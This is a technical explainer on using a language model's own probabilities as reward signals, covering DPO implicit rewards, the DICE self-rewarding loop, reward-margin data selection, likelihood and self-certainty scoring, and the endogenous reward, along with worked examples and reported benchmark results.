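Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, with reference probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and true rewards of 0 and 0.2, and that β is 0.1. The reward multiplies the second answer's weight by e², or about 7.4, so the weights are 0.8 and 1.48. Dividing each weight by their sum, Z(x) = 2.28, gives the optimal policy's probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65. The rewards recovered from the log-ratios are −0.08 and 0.12. Both are too low by β log Z(x), or 0.08, but their difference matches the true difference of 0.2. Every prompt has its own Z(x), so this offset cancels only between answers to the same prompt.

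### What survives imperfect training

If the policy were the exact optimum for people's true reward, the implicit reward would equal that reward apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. Real training falls short of this because it uses a limited number of preference pairs, people follow the Bradley-Terry model only roughly, and developers stop after a fixed number of steps.

The weaker claim that the current policy is the exact optimum for the reward β log(π_θ/π_ref) holds at every stage of training. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that any reward function can be written this way after adding an amount that depends only on the prompt, as long as the reference model gives every answer some probability. This form therefore doesn't restrict what a model can learn. But the same formula yields a reward even for a policy trained on random labels, so whether the ranking matches human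 preferences depends on the training data and on how the model generalises from them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) examines how this ranking can fail when answers are reworded.

The sign of the score is also easy to misread. During DPO, the implicit reward of the chosen answers often falls, which looks like a fault in training. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, explain it with one equation:

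$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

Both sides are zero at the start, when the two models are identical. Once the policy changes, the right side is negative, so the implicit reward of answers typical of the reference model must fall on average. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers, which makes those answers typical of it. When the researchers trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected summaries fell while the gap between them grew. Without the fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of the chosen summaries stayed above zero.

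A negative implicit reward therefore doesn't mean that an answer is bad. Swapping the two models in the equation shows that the policy's own answers score above zero on average. Answers A and B in the invented example both scored above zero.

### What the subtraction removes

Rearranging the definition of the implicit reward splits the sequence likelihood into two parts:

$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\hat r(x,y)$$

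In that example, the parts are as follows.

| | Answer A | Answer B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference log-probability | −36 | −70 | 34 |
| Change due to preference training | +6 | +10 | −4 |
| Policy log-probability | −30 | −60 | 30 |

Answer A has the higher summed likelihood because the reference model already gave it a much higher probability, largely due to its shorter length. Preference training slightly narrowed the gap between the two answers' likelihoods. The implicit reward measures only this change, so it ranks B first.

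Subtracting the reference model's log-probability from the trained model's removes the effect of fluency that both models share, but it keeps everything preference training changed, including unwanted biases. If annotators liked bullet points and the model learned to write more of them, bullet points will raise the implicit reward.

The change made by preference training can even be transferred to another model. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues describe earlier methods that start with a large model without preference training. These methods take the ratio of a small tuned model's token probabilities to those of its reference model, raise it to a power, and multiply the large model's token probabilities by the result. The two small models guide the output, but most of its fluency comes from the large model.

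### Scoring tokens and steps

An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so the implicit reward is one too:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, classify rewards by how often they are given: once at the end of the answer, after each reasoning step, or after every token. The implicit reward can be computed at all three frequencies from the same two forward passes.

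Being able to split a sum doesn't mean that each term is useful. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues showed what the terms mean for an optimal policy. Let V be the value of a partial answer, which is roughly the reward the policy can still expect from that point on, less the cost of departing from the reference model. If s_t is the text before token t and r_t is any reward for that token alone, then

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)} = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

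In preference training, the reward r_t is usually zero until the answer ends, so a token's score measures how much that token raised or lowered the answer's expected reward. A wrong digit halfway through a calculation should therefore get a low score, even though the training label covered the whole answer. Working out which parts of an answer earned or lost the reward is called credit assignment.

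They illustrated this with a summary of a Reddit post about a job interview. The poster had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 and was offered 38,000 for an entry-level job. In the summary, the researchers changed the offer to 250,000 and the job to a management position. The token rewards stood out at both errors and stayed about the same elsewhere. This was a hand-picked example from one small model, and the researchers call for larger studies.

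Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, proved a related result that doesn't require an optimal policy. The sum of the token rewards up to token t is

$$\sum_{i\le t}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})} = \beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{\le t})}\big[e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

The right side of the formula averages the implicit rewards of all the ways the reference model could finish the answer, with extra weight on the higher rewards. The running total therefore predicts the implicit reward of the finished answer. If that reward is inaccurate for the whole answer, the prediction will be inaccurate too.

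This matters because step labels take a lot of work to produce. A common automated method, Math-Shepherd, samples several continuations from each step and checks how many reach the right result. Labelling a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step means generating 80 continuations. Yuan, Li and colleagues instead trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on pairs of complete solutions, one correct and one incorrect. They then computed a reward for every step and scored each solution by its worst step. For each of three models, the table shows the percentage of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500 that are solved when a scorer picks one of the model's 64 solutions to each problem.

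| Scorer | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one solution) | 9.6 | 44.6 | 63.2 |
| Math-Shepherd, trained on step labels | 26.8 | 52.8 | 68.8 |
| Implicit reward | 28.8 | 57.0 | 72.2 |
| Implicit reward without the reference model | 27.8 | 57.6 | 73.2 |

The implicit reward beat the researchers' own version of Math-Shepherd for all three models, and adding step labels to its training did not improve it further.

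The last row fits poorly with the argument about subtraction. Leaving out the reference model at scoring time made almost no difference, even though the score then becomes the trained model's own log-probability. Solutions to one mathematics problem tend to use similar wording, so there may have been little shared fluency to remove. Meta had also already given the reference model preference training, which Yuan, Li and colleagues treat as a condition for leaving it out.

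A larger concern is that the training that produced the best scorer also made the model much worse at solving problems, and advocates of self-scoring want one set of weights to do both jobs. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solved 45.2% of MATH-500 before this training and 25.8% afterwards. A version trained with KTO, a loss that uses answers labelled good or bad without pairing them, improved slightly to 46.6% but was the weakest of the four kinds of scorer tested.

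*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces iStar, a method for training agents, which are language models that act over many turns. It uses a second language model to score the agent's actions. The agent attempts a task several times, and a check on the final outcome separates good attempts from bad ones. The second model is trained with DPO on pairs of whole attempts. Each action's reward is β times the log-ratio of the action's probability under the second model to its probability under the agent's previous version. The agent is trained on both these action rewards and the outcome reward.

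Liu and colleagues tested iStar on WebShop, a simulated shop where the agent must find and buy a requested item. With outcome rewards alone, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a success rate of 77.4%, and adding iStar raised it to 86.5%. PRIME, an earlier method that gives an implicit reward to every token, reached 81.5%. All three figures are averages of three runs. Liu and colleagues argue that token rewards are too noisy over long tasks and that a reward for a whole action averages out some of the noise.

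*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, lists iStar's main advantage as not needing an explicit reward model. But iStar does need a second language model to train alongside the agent, and the outcome check supplies new information at every step. The result supports using the log-ratio to spread a known outcome over the steps that led to it, but it is weaker evidence that a model can supply its own reward.

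### The advocates' argument

The implicit reward avoids the ties that whole-number grades produce, because log-ratios are almost never exactly equal. Chen and colleagues suspect that coarse grades explain why a self-judging version of their loop barely improved the stronger of their two models, whose answers were mostly good.

The implicit reward also needs no judging prompt and no generated text, so there is no rubric to get wrong. But scoring still takes computation. When Yuan, Li and colleagues timed the selection process, scoring the 8B model's solutions with two 8B models took about 1.4 times as much GPU time as writing them. For the 70B model's solutions, scoring took about a fifth as much GPU time as writing. They used specialised software to speed up the writing but not the scoring, so scoring would probably take relatively less time in a better-tuned system.

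Advocates mainly argue that the implicit reward draws on comparisons made by annotators, while a prompted judge applies a general idea of quality, guided by its prompt. A developer can use the implicit reward to extend those comparisons to answers that nobody has labelled. An explicit reward model does this too, but it stays fixed unless someone retrains it, while the implicit reward changes with every update to the policy.

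An updated score may contain no new information. In the first self-scored round, the labels come from a model that learned from outside preferences, but by the second round that model has also learned from its own labels. The human part of the signal can fade or become distorted, and how much remains depends partly on which earlier model serves as the reference.

### DICE

Chen and colleagues built their method, DICE, around these advantages and added two corrections. It starts from a model that has already been through DPO, together with that model's reference. One round works like this:

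1. The current policy writes 16 answers to each prompt.
2. Each answer gets an implicit reward, computed against the model from the previous round. In the first round, this is the original reference model.
3. A penalty proportional to length lowers the reward.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest penalised rewards become the chosen and rejected answers.
5. The new pairs are mixed with pairs from the original preference data, a step called experience replay.
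6. DPO trains the policy on the mixture for 300 steps, with the current policy as the new reference model.

After two rounds, length-controlled win rates rose by more than eight percentage points for both Zephyr 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B.

The penalty was necessary because the uncorrected labels were strongly biased towards long answers. In the first round, the chosen answer was on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected one. Annotators' preference for detailed answers probably explains part of this. Summing over tokens may also contribute, because the policy's own tokens have a positive log-ratio on average, so longer answers tend to get larger sums.

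Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues encountered a similar problem when they used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial answers at each step, to find high-likelihood summaries under a DPO-trained policy. Using five beams raised the win rate by 10 to 15%, but with more beams the summaries became extremely long and the win rate dropped.

DICE's corrected score is

$$\hat r_{\text{LR}}(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \alpha\,|y|$$

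where r̂(x, y) is the implicit reward and |y| is the answer's length in characters. Chen and colleagues chose α by trying random values and keeping the one that brought the average length difference between chosen and rejected answers closest to zero. A value of 0.023 brought it from 1,031 characters to −21, so the chosen answers were now very slightly shorter.

In the invented example, suppose the penalty is 0.01 per token. Answer A has 40 tokens, so its score falls from 0.6 to 0.2. Answer B has 100 tokens, so its score falls from 1.0 to 0.0. The ranking reverses, as it would with any penalty above about 0.0067 per token, and a round of DPO would now push the model towards A. The ranking now also depends on β. If β were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the same penalty would leave B ahead, with a score of 4.0 against 2.6 for A.

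Setting α this way assumes that better answers aren't longer on average. Chen and colleagues justify this with UltraFeedback, the preference dataset they used, where the average difference in length between preferred and rejected answers is close to zero. The assumption may suit general chat better than tasks where a complete answer has to be long. The method also corrects only the average, so a better answer can still lose because it is long.

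Replay addresses a different risk. The implicit reward is an imperfect substitute for people's preferences, and a model trained only on its own labels may keep reinforcing its mistakes. Replay mixes in the original pairs so that every round includes outside labels. Chen and colleagues describe these labels as human preferences, but *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) lists UltraFeedback as synthetic because an automated process scored its answers. The preferences that DICE reused in these experiments therefore came mostly from a machine.

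### Agreement with GPT-4o

Chen and colleagues also tested the labels directly. They asked GPT-4o to pick the better answer in each of 500 pairs written by Zephyr, then compared its picks with the labels from the implicit reward and two explicit reward models.

| Scorer | Preference pairs used in training | Agreement with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | about 60,000 | 0.698 |
| Explicit reward model, same data | about 60,000 | 0.624 |
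| Explicit reward model, more data | 555,000 | 0.656 |

The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 349 of the 500 pairs, the first explicit model on 312, and the second on 328. The comparison with the first explicit model is more informative because both scorers started from the same fine-tuned Mistral 7B and trained on the same preference data. With so few pairs, the difference between the implicit reward and the second explicit model could easily be due to chance.

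The choice of pairs also helped the implicit reward. The pairs came from DICE's first round, where each consists of the answers with the highest and lowest penalised implicit reward out of 16. The two answers therefore differ widely in implicit reward, though an explicit model may score them almost equally. Random pairs of Zephyr's answers would have been a fairer test. Even on these favourable pairs, GPT-4o's judgments differed from the implicit reward's ranking about three times in ten.

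Chen and colleagues limit their claim to a model's own answers. They acknowledge that explicit reward models do better on a wider range of tasks when they have plenty of data, and give the example of one trained on a million preferences.

### Selecting data by reward margin

The implicit reward can also be useful when trusted labels already exist. Qi and colleagues used it to decide which preference pairs were worth training on. They measured the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers:

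$$\Delta = \hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)$$

They then kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps, because the gradient of the DPO loss has a weight that shrinks as the gap Δ grows. Training on a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore changes the model little.

DICE does the opposite and keeps the pair with the widest gap. The two approaches are compatible because their labels have different sources. In DICE, the implicit reward supplies the label, and a wide gap makes a wrong label less likely. Qi and colleagues already had labels, so they could look for pairs that were difficult for the scorer.

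They computed the gaps using a Llama 3 8B model trained with iterative DPO and that model's fine-tuned predecessor, then trained other models on the selected pairs. The table compares the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps with the full data and with a random 10%. The first three result columns show the RewardBench accuracy of an explicit reward model built on Gemma 2 2B. The last three show the length-controlled win rate of a Llama 3.1 8B model after DPO. All figures are percentages.

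| Dataset | Accuracy, all data | Smallest gaps | Random | Win rate, all data | Smallest gaps | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.1 | 70.6 | 68.8 | 17.8 | 17.9 | 16.6 |
| Skywork | 78.1 | 75.9 | 71.9 | 18.1 | 20.6 | 19.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 73.3 | 70.2 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 17.5 |
| RLHFlow | 75.6 | 75.2 | 73.9 | 18.7 | 19.9 | 18.6 |

Selection beat random choice in every case, by 1 to 4 points in accuracy and by about 1 point in win rate. Compared with the full data, it gave lower reward-model accuracy on three of the four datasets and equal or higher win rates after DPO. On Skywork, a random tenth also beat the full data after DPO, so some of that gain came from training on less data. One large loss is not visible in the average. On RewardBench's reasoning pairs, accuracy was 83.5% for the reward model trained on all of Skywork and 61.4% for the one trained on the selected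 tenth.

"Smallest" here means lowest in numerical value, so negative gaps come first. A gap is negative when the implicit reward ranks the pair in the opposite order to the label. If at least a tenth of the pairs have negative gaps, which seems likely given the 70% agreement in DICE's test, then the scorer and the label disagree on every selected pair. Some of these would be hard cases that the scorer gets wrong, and others would be labelling errors. Qi and colleagues assume that gaps are zero or positive, so their theoretical argument doesn't explain why training on disagreements should help. The results suggest that the useful pairs outnumbered the bad labels in these datasets.

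### Dependence on earlier training

All these uses require preference training that has already worked. After poor training, the scores still vary but may have little to do with quality, and one can't tell this from the scores alone. Chen and colleagues call this a main limitation of DICE and warn that a badly trained implicit reward can make the whole loop collapse.

The details of the earlier training also affect how well the model scores answers. In tests by Yuan, Li and colleagues, the scorer trained with DPO averaged 50.4% and the one trained with KTO 45.7% across the three models and selections from 4, 16 and 64 solutions, though both used the same log-ratio and the same solutions. DPO also did badly when they had only two solutions per problem, partly because two solutions are often both right or both wrong. Adding preference pairs about general chat or programming didn't improve the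 scoring of mathematics.

Computing the reward that preference training leaves behind requires both the tuned model and its matching reference model, and Qi and colleagues note that these aren't always available. When a company releases only its finished chat model, outsiders can't compute the reward.

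## The case for the model's own probabilities

Sequence likelihood needs no reference model, preference labels or judging prompt, so outsiders can compute it even when a company has released only its finished chat model. The model already computes the token probabilities when it writes an answer, so a system that saves them can score that answer with almost no extra computation. Some commercial services also return these probabilities with the text, so outsiders can score answers without the weights.

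Scoring answers by the model's own probabilities takes little compute, but this is useful only if likely answers tend to be good ones. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal account of how a model could improve by using these probabilities. Training on its own output can't give a model new information, but the model may be capable of good answers that it rarely writes, and its probabilities may be enough to identify them.

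### How a model can miss its likeliest answer

Chat models usually either sample each token according to its probability or take the most probable token at every step, which is called greedy decoding. Neither method reliably produces the most probable complete answer. Suppose a model starts with "Yes" with probability 0.6 and "No" with probability 0.4. After "Yes", ten continuations are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 0.06. After "No", one continuation has a probability of 0.9, so that complete answer has a probability of 0.36. Greedy decoding starts with "Yes" and ends with an answer one-sixth as probable as the most probable one, which sampling produces only 36% of the time.

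Finding a model's most likely answer is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known fast method always works, but computing the probability of a given answer takes only one forward pass. This is a version of the generation-verification gap in which "verification" means computing a probability.

Huang and colleagues use the word sharpening for any process that moves a model towards answers it already scores highly by its own signal. The signal could be a judge's grade, but their theory uses the summed log-likelihood:

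$$r_{\text{self}}(x,y) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x), \qquad y^*(x) = \arg\max_y \, \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$$

Here π_base is the model before sharpening and y\* is its likeliest answer. A new model π̂ counts as (ε, δ)-sharpened if

$$P_{x}\big[\,\hat\pi(y^*(x)\mid x) \ge 1-\delta\,\big] \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the new model must give the old model's most likely answer at least 90% of the time on at least 95% of prompts. Partial sharpening is often enough in practice, because greedy decoding always finds the most likely answer once its probability is above one half.

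A method that learns from samples can only work if the likeliest answer turns up among them. The coverage coefficient measures how rare that answer is on average:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

If the likeliest answer has a probability of 0.02 on every prompt, the coefficient is 50. A batch of 50 samples contains that answer 64% of the time, and a batch of 150 contains it 95% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples any such method needs grows in proportion to this coefficient. Fine-tuning on the likeliest of many samples comes close to the best possible rate. They also describe a method that avoids the limit by exploring unusual answers, but its benefit depends on the model having a suitable mathematical structure.

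A coefficient of 50 is plausible when the answer is a number or a single word, but it can be much larger for long answers. Answer A in the invented example had a log-probability of −30, so if it were the model's most likely answer, the coefficient for that prompt would be about ten trillion. Huang and colleagues ease the requirement by accepting any answer that is nearly as likely as the most likely one.

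The theorems are about finding likely answers, and they would hold even for a model whose most likely answers were nonsense. The idea that likely answers are good is an assumption that only experiments can test.

### Four scores from the same forward pass

Summed log-likelihood is only one of the scores that a developer can compute from the model's probabilities. Let p_t be the model's distribution over its vocabulary V at step t, and let T be the number of tokens in the answer. Four common scores are

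$$\begin{aligned}
\text{sum} &= \sum_t \log p_t(y_t) \\
\text{average} &= \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p_t(y_t) \\
\text{negative entropy} &= \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \sum_{v\in V} p_t(v)\log p_t(v) \\
\text{self-certainty} &= \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t\Big[-\log \lvert V\rvert - \frac{1}{\lvert V\rvert}\sum_{v\in V}\log p_t(v)\Big]
\end{aligned}$$

U is the uniform distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Perplexity is the exponential of minus the average log-probability per token. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) studies negative entropy and self-certainty, among other rewards.

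The sum and the average depend on the probability of each token the model wrote. Negative entropy and self-certainty depend on the whole distribution at each step, whichever token the model then picked. Here are two possible distributions over an invented vocabulary of four tokens:

| Probabilities of the four tokens | Negative entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | −0.43 | 1.24 |
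| 0.90, 0.098, 0.001, 0.001 | −0.34 | 2.67 |

If the model draws the second token from the first distribution, the step's log-probability is −3.0 instead of −0.1, which lowers the likelihood. The step's negative entropy and self-certainty stay the same. A strange word choice may therefore not lower these two scores unless it also makes the model less certain about what comes next.

Self-certainty more than doubles between the two rows, although the top token has a probability of 0.90 in both. The measure gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so it depends mainly on how low a probability the model assigns to the unlikely ones. In a real vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, nearly all the weight falls on tokens that the model would almost never write at that point.

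### Short answers and repetitive ones

Summed likelihood can strongly favour short answers. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 40-token answer has a summed log-probability of −4.2 and a 200-token answer has −21.1. The short answer is about 20 million times more probable only because it has fewer tokens. Dividing each sum by the number of tokens gives both answers the same score, −0.105.

The average has a different fault, which is that it can favor repetitive answers. Once a sentence has appeared, the model often gives a second copy a higher probability, and a third copy a higher one still. Suppose a ten-token sentence has a log-probability of −10 the first time, −3 the second time, −1 the third time and −0.5 each time after that. Ten copies total −17.5 over 100 tokens. The table compares them with two other invented answers.

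| Answer | Tokens | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line reply | 5 | −4 | −0.80 |
| Full answer | 100 | −60 | −0.60 |
| One sentence written ten times | 100 | −17.5 | −0.175 |

The sum ranks the one-line reply first, and the average ranks the repeated sentence first. Both rank the full answer below the repeated sentence. Negative entropy and self-certainty can in principle also favor repetition, because the next-token distribution becomes very concentrated once a model starts repeating itself.

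Researchers found both faults before chat assistants existed. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used an exact search to find the most probable output of an English-to-German translation model. For more than half of the sentences, that output was empty. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) found that searching for highly probable text with GPT-2 produced bland, repetitive passages, and that a phrase became more probable each time it was repeated.

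Those models are very old by 2026 standards, and an exact search is also much more thorough than picking the likeliest of 50 samples. If a model gives an empty answer a probability of one in a million, about one in 20,000 batches of 50 samples will contain it. Likelihood can therefore work well for choosing among ordinary samples even when the single likeliest answer is terrible. The risk grows as a search or training process optimizes more strongly for likelihood.

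Newer work finds that averaged scores also have a length bias, towards long answers. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) compared several confidence measures on reasoning problems and found that all except self-certainty tended to favour longer answers. Self-certainty was also the only one whose selections kept improving as the number of samples grew. A likely reason for the bias is that later tokens in a solution have more text before them and are easier to predict, which raises a long answer's average.

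Even very high confidence doesn't guarantee that an answer is right. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves this for a wide class of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. If such a model is highly confident and correct on a long enough input, there is another input on which it is wrong and almost as confident. The log-perplexity of that wrong prediction approaches zero, the best possible value. The paper is about using perplexity to choose between models, and its proof doesn't show how common such inputs are.

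### Tasks with one short correct answer

Confidence is most likely to work as a score when a question has one correct answer that a program can check. Huang and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 or earlier on six such tasks: two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH), a set of true-or-false logic questions, and multiple-choice questions in college biology, chemistry and physics. The largest open model had 14 billion parameters. Each model wrote 50 answers to each question, usually showing its working, and the researchers kept the answer with the highest summed log-likelihood.

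This beat a single random sample for every combination of model and task. Results against greedy decoding were more mixed. Every model improved on at least one task, and at least one model improved on every task, but seven improvements among the 42 combinations would be enough for both to be true. Huang and colleagues describe the improvement as frequent, not universal.

They also found that, in every combination they examined, correct answers tended to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones across the whole distribution. Length could explain some of this, since incorrect solutions may be longer. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because selecting answers by the per-token average also improved on greedy decoding, generally by more than selecting by the sum did.

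Most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20 samples, and in some cases accuracy fell as the number of samples grew. One cause was a weak starting model. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, did so poorly on some tasks that its likelihoods were a bad guide to correctness. The other cause was the bias toward short answers. On GSM8K, the likeliest samples from GPT-3.5 were often short and left out the working, which made them less accurate.

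Majority voting avoids some of these problems. The model writes many solutions, and the final answer that appears most often wins. This estimates a different kind of likelihood, in which all solutions with the same final answer are added together:

$$r_{\text{vote}}(x,y) = \sum_{y' :\, \text{ans}(y') = \text{ans}(y)} \pi_{\text{base}}(y'\mid x)$$

Suppose the model can reach the correct result, 42, through 15 solutions that each have a probability of 2%, while one wrong solution has a probability of 5%. Sequence likelihood selects the wrong solution because it is the most likely single text, while voting selects 42, which has a total probability of 30%. In Huang and colleagues' tests, voting also generally improved on greedy decoding more than summed likelihood did.

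With 50 samples, the models almost always produced at least one correct answer, so a better way of choosing among the samples could in theory have raised accuracy much further. This result is less impressive for true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, where 50 guesses would nearly always include the right answer. It is better evidence on the mathematics problems that the models could solve questions they usually got wrong.

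### Open-ended writing

Voting doesn't work for a letter of condolence, because good letters needn't share a final answer. Ranking by sequence likelihood can also fail, because the probability is split among many good letters. If 10,000 equally good letters share 90% of the probability equally, each has 0.009%. A stock reply with a probability of 0.1% would score about eleven times higher than any of them, even though the model writes a good letter 90% of the time.

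Small changes in wording cause a similar problem. Pan and colleagues point out that any change to a token sequence puts the model in a different and probably unfamiliar state, and suggest this is one reason reward model scores can shift when an answer is reworded. Sequence likelihood is at least as sensitive to rewording, since replacing a common word with a rare synonym directly lowers it.

*Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal* (Zhang, Chong and colleagues, 2025) measured how well an answer's log-probability matches preferences and ratings in general chat, using eight sets of preference pairs and four sets of quality-rated single answers. The table gives the average pairwise accuracy over the eight preference sets, the accuracy on two of them, and the average correlation with the ratings.

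| Model | Accuracy, all eight sets (%) | RewardBench, easy chat (%) | SHP (%) | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 7B | 58.5 | 86.6 | 45.8 | 0.15 |
| Zephyr 7B | 57.6 | 80.2 | 40.5 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2 7B | 56.7 | 86.0 | 40.8 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 56.3 | 86.3 | 42.6 | 0.11 |

Log-probability did well on RewardBench's easy chat pairs, where one answer is usually much worse than the other, but over all eight sets it was only 6 to 9 points better than guessing. A correlation of 0.15 means log-probability accounts for about 2% of the variation in the ratings.

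All four models scored below 50% on SHP, a collection of Reddit replies ranked by users' votes. The test had 18,409 pairs, so chance can't explain this. Log-probability carried some information about which reply users preferred, but they tended to prefer the one with the lower log-probability. This could happen if the models gave higher probability to short or conventional replies while voters liked detail or originality.

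These figures probably underestimate how well a model can rank its own answers, because most of the text came from other writers. A model's own samples are more alike in style, so their scores vary less for irrelevant reasons. Still, the figures differ enough from those for mathematics that a result on one kind of task is weak evidence about the other.

### A reward derived from next-token training

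Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) make a much stronger claim in *Generalist Reward Models*. They argue that ordinary next-token training already produces a general reward function, which they call the endogenous reward, and that developers can extract it without further training.

The argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is given and the aim is to find behaviour that earns a lot of it. Here, the expert is whoever wrote the training text, and each token is an action.

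A language model first computes a number called a logit for every possible next token and then converts the logits into probabilities. Li and colleagues treat the logit as a Q-value, which measures how good an action is once its later consequences are included. Write s_t for the text before token t, Q(s, a) for the logit of token a after text s, and α for a positive constant. Then

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\alpha}}, \qquad V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$$

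V(s) is the value of the text so far. One form of inverse reinforcement learning looks for the Q-values that make the expert's tokens as probable as possible, which is also what next-token training does. The trained model's logits therefore solve both problems. The reward for a single token is its Q-value minus the value of the text that results from adding it:

$$\hat r(s_t,y_t) = Q(s_t,y_t) - V(s_{t+1}) = \alpha\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t) + V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1})$$

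When one adds up the rewards for a finished answer, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. They all cancel except the value of the prompt, given that the value after the last token is set to zero:

$$\sum_t \hat r(s_t,y_t) = \alpha\log\pi(y\mid x) + V(x)$$

V(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so the endogenous reward ranks complete answers in exactly the same order as summed log-likelihood, with the same bias toward short ones. Li and colleagues derive this equation themselves. Their theory adds a reason to trust likelihood but no new way to rank finished answers.

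That reason depends on a strong assumption about the training text. The expert must choose answers with a probability that rises exponentially with their true reward, so that more common answers are better ones. Carefully edited reference works might come close to meeting this condition. A large collection of web pages contains popular mistakes, which would earn high rewards because many people wrote them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model could reward itself for false or harmful output that fits the patterns it has learned.

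They also prove a limit on the error. Suppose someone uses the endogenous reward to predict the probability that one answer is better than another. The prediction differs from the true probability by at most

$$\frac{\alpha H \varepsilon_\pi}{2}$$

where H is the answer's length and ε_π is the largest difference between the model's log-probability and the expert's for any token. The bound grows with length. For a 500-token answer with α = 1, it says nothing useful unless the largest error is below 0.004, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. No real model is likely to match its training text that closely at every token.

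### The endogenous reward on benchmarks

Li and colleagues tested the reward on RM-Bench, a set of preference pairs designed to separate substance from style. In its hard pairs, the worse answer is presented more elaborately. The endogenous reward and both judges in the table used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while Skywork is an explicit reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B. Figures are percentages, and the average is over three levels of difficulty.

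| Scorer | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Judge, "yes" or "no" | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |
| Judge, pairwise | 55.1 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 80.4 | 51.7 | 61.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |

The endogenous reward matched the best explicit reward model in the comparison and beat both judges on average. Its largest advantage was in chat, where it led the yes-or-no judge by almost 25 points. It was close to chance in mathematics and code, and no better than chance on the hard pairs, where the yes-or-no judge reached 57.8%. The judges had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so their scores don't show judge prompting at its best.

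These results are weaker evidence for likelihood than they seem, because Li and colleagues didn't use the plain sum in the experiment. They gave early tokens more weight, on the grounds that the beginning of an answer influences everything after it:

$$\text{score}(x,y) = \sum_t \max(0.93^{\,t-1},\, 0.03)\;\hat r(s_t,y_t)$$

In a 300-token answer, the first ten tokens carry about a third of the total weight. This weighting reduces the penalty for length, because each token after about the 50th counts only 3% as much as the first. It also stops the intermediate values from cancelling, so the score depends on more than the answer's token probabilities.

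Adding the same constant to every logit at one step changes V at that step but leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so next-token training doesn't directly determine that constant. The constant can affect the ranking in the weighted sum, where some values remain, although it can't in the plain sum. The benchmark score may therefore partly depend on a quantity that the theory doesn't determine. The comparison also doesn't include ordinary summed or averaged likelihood, which would have shown how much the extra terms matter.

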